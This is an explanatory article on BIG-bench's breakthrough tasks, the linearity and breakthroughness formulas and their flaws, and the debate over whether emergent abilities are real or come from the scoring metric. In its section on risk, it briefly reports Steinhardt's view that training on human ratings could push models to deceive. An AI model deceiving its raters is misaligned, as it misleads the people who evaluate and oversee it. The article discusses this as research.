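# BIG-bench breakthrough tasks and the breakthroughness metric

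## What BIG-bench tested and how its breakthroughness score works

BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has fixed questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers, so researchers can compare models. "Beyond the Imitation Game", the 2022 paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that performance improved steadily with model size on most tasks. On others, scores stayed near zero across a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. The paper calls these rises breakthroughs and defines two metrics, linearity and breakthroughness, to distinguish the two patterns. Researchers have since argued about whether a breakthrough marks a new ability in the model or results from the scoring method.

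According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled the 204 tasks in BIG-bench. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of those researchers, gives the number of institutions as 132 and lists linguistics, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and science among the subjects. The contributors wanted problems that were beyond the models of the time. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, mentions ten criteria for choosing tasks, including that a task make sense to people and that it not be solvable by memorizing the internet. The tasks include finding the chess move that wins the game, guessing a film from a row of emojis, and playing a part in a mock trial. Human raters also did the tasks, with web search allowed. No model beat the best rater on any task, but some beat the average rater.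 On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the best model scored about 76 percent and the average person about 61.

BIG-bench is no longer a useful test of the strongest models. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, reported that the latest models scored above 90 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 difficult tasks, and that developers had dropped it from their evaluation reports. They wrote a harder replacement for each of the 23 tasks. This doesn't affect the argument over breakthroughs, because that argument is about how performance changes from small models to large ones, and the records of that change date from 2020 to 2022.

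### Models, prompts and marking

The BIG-bench team ran the tasks on several model families, which are sets of models of different sizes that a developer built and trained in much the same way. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues collected the public records of these runs and kept 56,143 of them, covering 51 models.

| Family | Developer | Released | Sizes (parameters) |
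|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 125 million to 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | November 2021 | 44 million to 280 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 8, 62 and 540 billion |
| BIG-G | Google | June 2022 | 2 million to 137 billion |
| BIG-G Sparse | Google | June 2022 | 51 million to 46 billion |

BIG-G derives from Google's dialogue model LaMDA, which seems to be why later papers often use the name "LaMDA" when discussing BIG-bench results. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text.

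Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The other common measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A scaling curve plots each model as a point, with scale on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each doubling of scale takes up the same width. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that the curves look much the same with either measure, because compute grew roughly in line with parameters in most model families.

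Language models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability it gives to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This product can change a great deal without changing the model's score.

The testers used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before a new question in the text the model reads. They did not train the models on BIG-bench tasks, and prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) includes a two-shot prompt from the task date_understanding. In one of the solved examples, today is 4/19/1969 and the problem is to find yesterday's date. In the new question, yesterday was April 30, 2021,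 and the model has to pick today's date from five options. Xia and colleagues followed BIG-bench's procedure and counted the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's answer.

Most of what follows depends on two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Exact string match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target text and 0 otherwise. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. BIG-bench has a preferred rule for each task. When Ye and colleagues filtered the records, they kept only tasks that used one of these two rules or ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures overlapping wording. This kept 93 percent of the records they had at that stage.

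Averaged over many tasks, performance improved rather little with model size. BIG-G's mean accuracy on multiple-choice tasks with three solved examples rose from nearly 33 percent at a few million parameters to around 42 percent at over a hundred billion. An average like that can hide a task on which performance stayed flat for most of the range and then jumped, and the two BIG-bench scores are used to find such tasks.

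### The two formulas

The formulas below apply to one task, one model family and one marking rule. The scores, in order of model size, are y₁, y₂, … yₙ. Each difference yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ between neighboring models is a step, so n models give n − 1 steps. The formulas are as given in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026). *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives the same expression for B and reuses it as an "emergence score".

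I = sign(argmax y − argmin y) × (max y − min y)

L = I ÷ √(mean of the squared steps)

B = I ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

I is the overall improvement. Its size is the gap between the best and the worst score in the list. Argmax y is the position of the best score and argmin y the position of the worst, so the sign is positive when the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score does, and negative when performance falls with size. (Xia and colleagues print argmax twice in the sign term. Taken literally, that would make both numbers zero for every curve. It is a misprint.)

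Linearity (L) and breakthroughness (B) share this numerator and differ only in how they summarize the steps. Both square the steps to remove the minus signs, then L takes the mean of the squares and B takes the median. A square root returns the result to the units of the score. One huge step can greatly increase the mean but doesn't affect the median, which is the middle value in a sorted list. B therefore counts how many typical steps would fit into the whole improvement. If the typical step is tiny and the improvement is large, one or two steps must account for nearly all of the improvement.

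Some invented curves over six model sizes show how this plays out.

| Curve | Scores, smallest model to largest | L | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even rise | 0, 0.12, 0.24, 0.36, 0.48, 0.60 | 5 | 5 |
| Late jump | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.60 | 2.4 | 60 |
| Late jump, flatter start | 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.60 | 2.3 | 600 |
| Early jump | 0, 0.56, 0.57, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 | 2.4 | 60 |
| Single spike | 0.10, 0.11, 0.60, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 | 1.6 | 50 |
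| Small jump | 0.500, 0.501, 0.500, 0.501, 0.530, 0.531 | 2.4 | 31 |

For the even rise, every step is 0.12, so the mean and median squared steps are equal, and L and B are both 0.60 ÷ 0.12 = 5. For the late jump, the steps are 0.01 four times and then 0.56. The mean squared step is (4 × 0.0001 + 0.3136) ÷ 5 = 0.0628, whose root is about 0.25, so L is 0.60 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.4. The median squared step is 0.0001, whose root is 0.01, so B is 0.60 ÷ 0.01 = 60. Both measures work as intended here. The two curves both rise from 0 to 0.60, but B is twelve times as large for the one that jumps.

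### What the numbers leave out

L is at most n − 1. The improvement is a sum of steps between the worst and best scores, so it cannot exceed the combined size of all n − 1 steps. That combined size is n − 1 times the average step size, which never exceeds the root mean square of the steps. L equals n − 1 only when every step is identical. A curve that is flat except for one upward jump has L = √(n − 1), about 2.2 for six models, which is the lowest value for any curve that rises without dipping. Curves with lower values go up and down. This fits a remark by Zhao and colleagues that the low-linearity tasks in BIG-bench have oscillating curves.

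L depends on how many models the developer trained. PaLM came in three sizes, which makes two steps, so a perfectly straight PaLM curve has L = 2, less than the 2.4 of the late jump over six sizes. With only two steps, B equals L because the median of two numbers is their mean, so B adds no information about breakthroughs in PaLM.

The formula puts no upper limit on B. The late jump with a flatter start differs from the plain late jump only in that its small steps are 0.001 instead of 0.01. The two curves would be hard to tell apart on a plot, and L barely changes, but B rises from 60 to 600. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted B for all BIG-bench tasks on an axis that runs to 600, so they at least allowed for values this large in real data. When a curve jumps late, the denominator depends on the differences among the models that fail the task. These differences may be mostly noise, yet they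 can change B tenfold.

B is undefined when more than half of the steps between consecutive scores are zero, because the median step is then zero and the formula divides by it. For example, five scores of zero followed by 0.60 would be a clear breakthrough, but four of the five steps are zero, so B can't be calculated. This is not rare under exact string match, where small models may get every question wrong. Anyone who ranks tasks by B has to decide how to handle these cases, which are among the most important.

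The number of questions in a task also limits B. If a task has N questions and each earns 1 or 0, two unequal task scores differ by at least 1/N. With five steps between six models, B therefore cannot exceed N when it is defined. Wei and colleagues mention that one BIG-bench task, logical arguments, has only 32 examples. On six models its B could not exceed 32, however sharp the jump, while a task with a thousand questions could reach several hundred with a curve of the same shape. Ye and colleagues left out subtasks with fewer than 100 examples for the related reason that small samples make the scores themselves unstable.

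The denominators do not depend on the order of the steps. Ye and colleagues quote the BIG-bench definition of linearity as "the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale", and the matching definition of breakthroughness refers to a task that a model can learn only beyond some critical size. The formula for B can also give high values to curves that do not fit that definition. The early jump in the table has the same steps as the late jump in a different order, so it also has B = 60, although every model but the smallest can do the task. The single spike has B = 50, although only one mid-sized model did well, perhaps by luck, and the scores of the larger ones fell back. The spike's L of 1.6 does separate it from the other curves, so the two numbers together are better than either alone. Even so, Xia and colleagues found the pair insufficient for picking out tasks and also checked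 the curves by eye.

Neither formula includes the gaps between model sizes. Suppose a score rises by 0.05 with every doubling of size, and a developer trains models of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 256 billion parameters. The last gap is four doublings wide, so the scores are 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40. These scores form a straight line on a logarithmic size axis, but they give L = 4 and B = 8, while evenly spaced models would have given 5 for both. The effect is modest here, but spacing differs a good deal between real model families. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei puts the factor between neighboring sizes at about 8 for PaLM and about 2 for LaMDA.

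The formulas also do not use the chance level or the absolute size of the gain. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by ten, leaves L and B unchanged. The small jump in the table shows why this is a problem. Its scores start at 0.500, the expected score for blind guessing on two-option questions, and end three points higher, yet B is 31. If the task had 1,000 questions, the difference between two models that both guessed independently at random would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a step of 2.9 points could easily arise by chance. Two-option tasks are common in this area. Kazemi and colleagues count 8 among the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

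B is still useful as a quick filter for finding curves worth looking at among a couple of hundred tasks, and a high value does mean that most of the steps were small compared with the total change. But it is a poor measure of how large or important a breakthrough is, and a ranking of tasks by B partly reflects how little the scores varied among the models that failed each task.

### Which tasks broke through, and a caution from BIG-bench's own authors

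The BIG-bench paper marked qa_wikidata and linguistic_mappings as high in linearity and modified_arithmetic as high in breakthroughness, according to Ye and colleagues. Wei and colleagues describe the arithmetic task as three-digit addition and subtraction, plus two-digit multiplication. The split follows a broader pattern in the BIG-bench results. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, performance improved gradually on tasks that rely on knowledge or memorization, while breakthroughs occurred on tasks with several steps or components and on tasks with brittle metrics, where a small change in the output can flip the result.

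Of these two sources of breakthroughs, the need for several steps is a property of the task, while a brittle metric is the tester's choice. The BIG-bench paper reported in 2022 that breakthroughs depend on how the tester specifies the task. Wei, a co-author, cites the relevant part by its heading, "Breakthrough behavior is sensitive to details of task specification". The log-probability of the target, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, improves smoothly as models grow, even where the ordinary score stays flat and then jumps.

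Both can be true of the same models, as a calculation shows. Suppose the smallest of six models gives the exact target text a probability of 0.000005, and each larger model multiplies that by ten, so that the sixth reaches 0.5. Log-probability then rises in equal steps, and L = B = 5. If each model instead writes an answer by sampling tokens from its own probabilities, and the answer is marked by exact string match, the expected score is the probability of the target. The six expected scores are therefore 0.000005, 0.00005, 0.0005, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, which lowers L to about 2.5 and raises B to 111. A tester with only a few hundred questions would see zeros for the first three models and a score near zero for the fourth.

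Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on six BIG-bench tasks in LaMDA, using cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability, where lower is better). On all six, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary score was still close to chance. Zhao and colleagues cite BIG-bench for another way in which a task's specification matters. To do well on a multiple-choice test, a model needs the relevant knowledge and must also answer in the required format. They attribute the sudden rises on such tests to the format requirement. A model that has the knowledge but can't yet reply with a valid option scores zero, the same as a model without the knowledge.

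A value of B therefore depends on the task, the model family and the marking rule. Calling modified_arithmetic a breakthrough task without naming the marking rule is incomplete, because the BIG-bench paper showed that the rule could change the result.

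## The case that breakthrough tasks show emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues treated the BIG-bench breakthroughs as examples of a more general phenomenon. Their 2022 survey calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not. By this they meant a pattern in which the score stays near the level of random guessing until scale passes some threshold, then climbs well above that level. Read literally, though, their definition would cover almost any improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with professional basketball players, who can do things they could not do at age five but got there by small improvements.

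Wei and colleagues took the broader idea of emergence from the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who took it from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" only for the sharp cases. Wei and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. Complexity scientists have a stricter standard. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence as the appearance of new higher-level properties that a simpler theory with fewer variables can describe, and does not count a jump in a test score as evidence of it.

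Breakthroughs are hard to predict from smaller models because scores can stay flat before they rise. If a developer has trained six models and all six score zero, extrapolating from those scores gives zero for the seventh. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, falls along a regular curve across more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this contrast to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day.

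Emergent abilities are therefore unpredictable partly by definition, since a task would not count as emergent if small models' scores could be used to predict the rise. The unpredictability also applies only to predictions made from the score itself. Another measurement of the same small models might predict the rise better, as critics later argued.

### Modified arithmetic

The task modified_arithmetic is the standard example. According to MERA, a Russian benchmark that reuses it, each question shows five completed sums and a sixth to finish, with an arrow in place of the equals sign. In three of the six subtasks, the arrow means "equals". In the other three, it means "add one to the result", so 102 + 435 gives 538 and 466 + 214 gives 681. Scoring requires an exact string match, so a model that adds perfectly but misses the hidden rule scores zero on half of the task.

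Wei and colleagues report that scores stay close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise.

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | Near zero |
| GPT-3 13B | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | Off the floor |
| LaMDA 29B | 132 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | Near zero |
| LaMDA 68B | 292 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Off the floor |

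GPT-3 13B and LaMDA 29B used the same compute, and LaMDA had twice the parameters, yet only GPT-3 scored above floor level. So neither compute nor parameter count sets a single threshold for all model families. LaMDA 68B was also trained on more than twice as much text as LaMDA 29B, so the rise on a plot against parameters looks steeper than parameters alone can explain.

Accuracy on ordinary three-digit addition had already followed a similar pattern in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues report that it was below 1 percent for every model under 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. The last two models differ almost fourteenfold in compute, with no GPT-3 model between them, so the rise within that gap could have been sudden or fairly steady.

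The best case for unpredictability comes from outside BIG-bench. In the Word in Context task, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the problem, and proposed a different kind of model. But PaLM kept the same general design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's developers had been wrong about what was needed. This is only one case, though, and Wei and colleagues picked it out afterwards.

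### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

To find out how common such curves are, two of the authors sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks in their analysis by judgement. They didn't use a formula such as breakthroughness because any formula needs a cut-off for "near-random", and they argued that choosing the cut-off would be just as subjective. The two worked together and were confident about every task they labeled emergent. Their published lists come to these totals.

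| Category | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | qa_wikidata, linguistic_mappings, simple_arithmetic |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | modified_arithmetic, word_unscrambling |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | emoji_movie, causal_judgment |
| Flat (no model beats chance) | 45 | checkmate_in_one, multistep_arithmetic |
| Other | 40 | truthful_qa, bbq_lite |

Sorting by eye avoids B's problems with chance levels and runs of zeros. The results also agree with the BIG-bench paper's examples of high linearity and high breakthroughness. But the two sorters worked together, so we don't know how often independent judges would agree. They set aside three tasks for having too few examples but kept logical arguments, which has 32 questions, among the emergent tasks.

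The "other" group contains 40 tasks. On 27 of them, models beat chance, but their performance didn't change consistently with size. On five, larger models did worse. The other eight had too few examples, incomplete results or some other peculiarity.

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later listed the same 67 emergent tasks by the model in which each first appeared. For 48 of them, that model was the largest in its family: GPT-3 175B for 15, LaMDA 137B for 8 and PaLM 540B for 25. In these cases, the whole rise is a single point at the end of the family's curve. A single point can establish that the largest model does something the smaller ones do not, but not whether the score jumped or had just begun a steady climb.

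No type of task clearly dominated. Among the keywords that BIG-bench contributors used to tag their tasks, those with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Most tags covered fewer than twenty tasks, so these rankings are fragile. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, which surprised the authors. Performance on tasks tagged as multi-step was often flat. This is hard to reconcile with the BIG-bench finding that breakthroughs favor tasks with several steps, unless many of those tasks needed a larger model than was available in 2022.

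### The authors' own checks on scoring

Wei and colleagues knew that exact string match could hide gradual progress. One of their checks, the cross-entropy comparison on six LaMDA tasks, did reveal early progress. On the three tasks where the model writes its answer, the loss curve also bends at about the scale where the score starts to rise. But they found nothing in the loss that a developer could have used to predict that scale.

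On the three multiple-choice tasks, loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right one as models grew. The authors attribute this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities, which can lower the loss on every option even though the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a small model answers two-option questions by always putting 0.999 on one option, and is right half the time. Its average loss on the correct answer is about 3.5. A larger model that puts 0.5 on each option has a loss of 0.69, about four fifths lower, though it is still guessing.

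Some of the hidden progress on these tasks may therefore be models becoming less overconfident. The gap between the right and wrong options is a better sign of learning, and in the LaMDA results that gap appeared only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose. This is the strongest part of the evidence on scoring, although it comes from only three tasks, and one of them, logical arguments, is very small.

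In another check, the authors rescored three generative tasks with every metric BIG-bench provides. These include BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate similarity. All give partial credit, and the jump appeared under all of them. The authors concluded that exact string match could not fully explain the jump. The check is weaker for short answers, because counting matching words is also all-or-nothing when the target is a single word or number. The authors left out word_unscrambling and repeat_copy_logic because word-level partial credit made no sense for those tasks.

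They also pointed to jumps on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a model to produce a long string correctly. However, multiple choice grade has its own cut-off, and Schaeffer and colleagues used this in their reply.

### Why there might be a threshold

Wei and colleagues offered two intuitions about the cause but acknowledged that these explained little. One is that a task may need more layers than a small model has. A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If each layer performs one step, a model with fewer than ten layers will fail a problem that takes ten steps, each depending on the one before.

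Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found a mechanism of this kind in small models. They trained GPT-2-style networks on invented facts, such as who instructs whom, then asked questions that chain two, three or four facts. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. They looked up the people in the chain layer by layer. Altering the first person in the chain had the strongest effect in the first layer, while altering later people had the strongest effect in deeper layers.

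They also proved a lower bound on depth for the worst case, assuming that the model's pattern of attention does not depend on the person asked about:

L ≥ k ÷ (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of steps, p the bits of numerical precision, d the width of the network and H its number of attention heads. The bound grows in proportion to k, which fits the intuition, but it is very loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound exceeds one layer only for questions that chain more than a million facts.

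The limiting factor in the experiments was the amount of training data. A breakthrough occurred with model size fixed: accuracy on four-step questions rose from about 6 percent with 50 times the base number of training questions to 100 percent with 100 times. Training on easier questions first reduced the amount needed from 100 times the base number to 5 times.

A ten-step calculation also does not always need ten layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes a divide-and-conquer method that combines neighboring steps into pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so that eight steps take three rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) trained transformers to track repeated reorderings of five objects. Each doubling of the sequence length took about five more layers. When depth was fixed, width had to grow exponentially with length. Depth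 therefore matters on such tasks, but the number of layers needed can grow much more slowly than the number of steps.

Evidence from ordinary pretrained models is less favorable. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier studies that found no sign that later layers combine partial results on multi-step problems. Those studies averaged over all tokens in an answer, which could hide an effect at one crucial token. None of this work links a particular BIG-bench jump to a particular number of layers.

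The other intuition is that a model needs enough parameters to store the facts a task calls for. Limited storage alone would produce a gradual rise in performance, because a model twice as large should hold about twice as many facts. But in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a sudden jump when they trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero up to a critical model size and then rose quickly to above 60 percent.

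They attribute the critical size to competition for the model's limited capacity. Training lowers the total loss, so a small model uses its capacity for common patterns in web text, where it reduces the loss most. In a large enough model, using more capacity for web text would reduce the loss less than storing biographies, so the model begins to store them. Raising the share of biographies in the training data lowered the critical size. Longer training barely helped, and a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

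The jump also appeared in validation loss (the loss on text held out from training), which is good evidence that a real threshold can exist. It is less clear how far this applies to BIG-bench, because the invented biographies were all equally frequent and so became worth storing at about the same model size. Real facts differ in frequency and should cross their thresholds at different sizes, which would smooth the curve. That would fit the gradual improvement on qa_wikidata and other knowledge tasks.

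### A threshold that moves

Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always emerges at the same scale. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM 62B beat chance where GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, although it had fewer parameters and used less training compute than either. They list three other tasks as first emerging with PaLM 8B. Because that is the smallest PaLM model, there is no smaller one that could show near-chance performance on those tasks.

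The authors suggest that the difference may come from PaLM's training text, which has more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from design choices such as splitting numbers into digits. They did not test this, since retraining models of that size to isolate each change would have cost too much. The model size needed for instruction following also fell. Researchers first found that training on written instructions helped only models of 68 billion parameters or more, but others soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

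The concession narrows the definition a good deal. "Present in larger models" has to mean present in larger models built the same way, and a threshold measured in one model family is a poor guide to the threshold in another.

### Why the authors connected emergence with risk

If useful abilities can appear without warning, harmful ones might too. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) gave the example of hacking, where a sudden gain could enable misuse before anyone had time to respond. He also expected that training models on human ratings would increase their incentive to deceive, and that they would become more able to do so as they improved. Ganguli and colleagues argued that because loss falls predictably with scale, large models are a safer investment, so developers keep building them without knowing which abilities will appear.

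Emergent abilities may also go undetected, because tests find only the abilities that someone thought to test for. Wei and Tay (2022) note in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that nobody explicitly trains models to have these abilities, so researchers may not know everything a current model can do.

The BIG-bench curves support this argument by analogy, since the tasks are mostly harmless. Wei and colleagues also list risks that change with scale whether or not they meet the definition of emergence, such as larger models memorizing more of their training data. Much of Steinhardt's case doesn't depend on sharp jumps. He estimated that new abilities take between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. If so, even a fairly smooth rise could be too fast for them to keep up with.

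## The case that breakthroughs come from the choice of metric

In April 2023, Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University argued that models improve smoothly with size, and that many of the reported breakthroughs come from scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. The BIG-bench paper had already raised this possibility. Schaeffer and colleagues turned it into a formula, drew predictions from it and tested them.

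"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" defines an emergent ability as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model's outputs, which is narrower than Wei and colleagues' one-line definition. The paper's argument concerns only those two properties, and it does not dispute that large models can do things that small ones can't.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts from a model family in which the cross-entropy loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

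loss = (N ÷ c)^α, where c > 0 and α < 0

The constant c sets the level of the loss, and α sets how fast it falls as models grow. If α is −0.3, a model ten times as large has about half the loss. The argument holds for any formula in which the loss falls smoothly with model size.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, p, that the model gives to the correct token. Reversing the logarithm gives:

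p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N ÷ c)^α)

With α = −0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the loss, which replaces p with its square root. If a model with 1 billion parameters has p = 0.50, then models with 10, 100 and 1,000 billion have p = 0.71, 0.84 and 0.92, so p rises gradually, without a jump.

Now suppose that the target answer is k tokens long, and that the model's chance of getting one token right does not depend on whether it got the others right. Then:

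expected exact match score ≈ p^k

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ k(1 − p)

The number of wrong tokens is roughly the token edit distance, which is the number of token changes, additions and removals needed to turn the output into the target. The true distance is a little larger because the formula doesn't count missing or surplus tokens.

The table shows both scores for five models when the target is 20 tokens long. The last column gives the chance that a model would answer none of the questions correctly on a 100-question test.

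| p | Wrong tokens | Exact match | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.000001 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.00004 | 99.6% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.0008 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.012 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.12 | Under 0.1% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by two at each step. Negating these counts, so that higher is better, gives L = B = 4, the values for a perfectly even rise over five models. Under exact match, the same five models have L ≈ 2.2 and B ≈ 16, and nine tenths of the improvement comes in the last step.

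A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 0.01, so the first three models will almost certainly score zero and appear to have no ability. The model with p = 0.7 answers about one question in 1,250 correctly, but a tester would need about 1,250 questions to expect one correct answer.

The effect depends heavily on the length of the target. With a five-token target, the same values of p give exact match scores of 0.03, 0.08, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.59, and B is only 4.3. Short answers, such as the few digits of an arithmetic answer, produce a curve that starts near zero only if p itself starts low.

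Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend it because it produces curves like the published ones. Errors often occur together, because a model may get every token right if it knows the method and most of them wrong if it doesn't. If a model answered 90 percent of questions perfectly and got every token wrong on the rest, its per-token accuracy p and its exact match score would both be 0.9, but the formula would give an exact match score of 0.12. The formula can therefore greatly exaggerate how much exact match distorts a curve.

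Multiple choice grade can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because it gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. Suppose five models of increasing size give the right answer to a two-option question probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. Their grades are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls gradually from 0.49 to 0.16. The scoring rule therefore explains a jump on one question, but a task's score is an average over many. If the right option overtakes the wrong one at different model sizes on different questions, the average rises gradually. For a whole task to jump, the grades on many questions must change from 0 to 1 at about the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

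The derivation also assumes that loss on the task itself falls smoothly. The power laws that Schaeffer and colleagues cite describe loss averaged over a large body of text, and the answers to any one BIG-bench task would be a tiny part of that text. Loss on those answers could drop suddenly without visibly changing the average. So the derivation shows that smooth improvement can look like a breakthrough, but evidence that this happened has to come from measurements on particular tasks.

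### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

The most direct test used GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions, because outsiders could query them. Four sizes were available in March 2023: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had these models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on four- and five-digit answers stayed low and then jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, scores rose gradually with model size, so the difference between the two curves came entirely from the scoring rule.

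They then generated more test questions and went back to exact match. Every model now scored above chance, including the smallest, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as p^k predicts. This is the more convincing result because it uses the same scoring rule that produced the jump and shows that the small models' apparent zeros were low but real scores.

There is still little evidence about how smooth the improvement was. The plot has only four models, and the largest two differ 26-fold in size, from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, so a sudden gain between them would not show.

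The tasks were also plain arithmetic, without the hidden rule that applies in half of modified_arithmetic. Partial credit would be misleading on questions with that rule. A model that answers 537 when the rule requires 538 has failed to apply the rule but still gets two of the three digits right, so a smooth rise in partial credit could simply show that models were getting better at ordinary addition.

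### Counting metrics across BIG-bench

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to work from published scores. They reasoned that if an ability really appears at a certain scale, the jump should show up under every reasonable metric. They calculated B, which they called the "emergence score", for combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-bench. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, including exact string match, multiple choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum.

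That count depends on how high a curve's B must be to qualify. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent have a B of 8.5, although most of the improvement comes in the last step. The 20-token example has a B of 16, so a cut-off of 100, for example, would exclude it, even though it exactly follows Schaeffer and colleagues' own model of a false jump. The absence of very high values under the other 34 metrics is therefore weak evidence that performance under them is smooth.

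Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps will occur by chance because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but the figures they multiply (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families) give 88,000. The warning is reasonable at either number, particularly for tasks with few questions.

Wei and colleagues found that jumps on three generative tasks persisted under metrics that give partial credit, which seems to count against the whole explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues give a partial answer in their appendix, which is that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, are themselves sharp. BLEU multiplies together the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a three-word output identical to its target can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum fell steeply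 when the chance of a wrong token rose from 5 to 10 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues offer no such analysis of BLEURT, the trained rating model, under which the jumps also appeared.

### The 92 percent figure

Because B can only suggest emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the count with Wei's hand-labeled list of emergent abilities. The listed abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92 percent of them appeared under multiple choice grade or exact string match.

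BIG-bench uses some of its 39 metrics far more than others, so the concentration of emergent tasks in two of them is less remarkable than it sounds. Several metrics, such as gender_minority_bias_score, look specific to a few tasks. When Ye and colleagues filtered the public records, 93 percent of those left at that step used one of the two all-or-nothing metrics or ROUGE-L-Sum. The comparison is imperfect because it counts records instead of tasks, covers three metrics instead of two, and leaves out tasks that run as programs. But it suggests that the two all-or-nothing metrics dominate BIG-bench as a whole, not just its emergent tasks.

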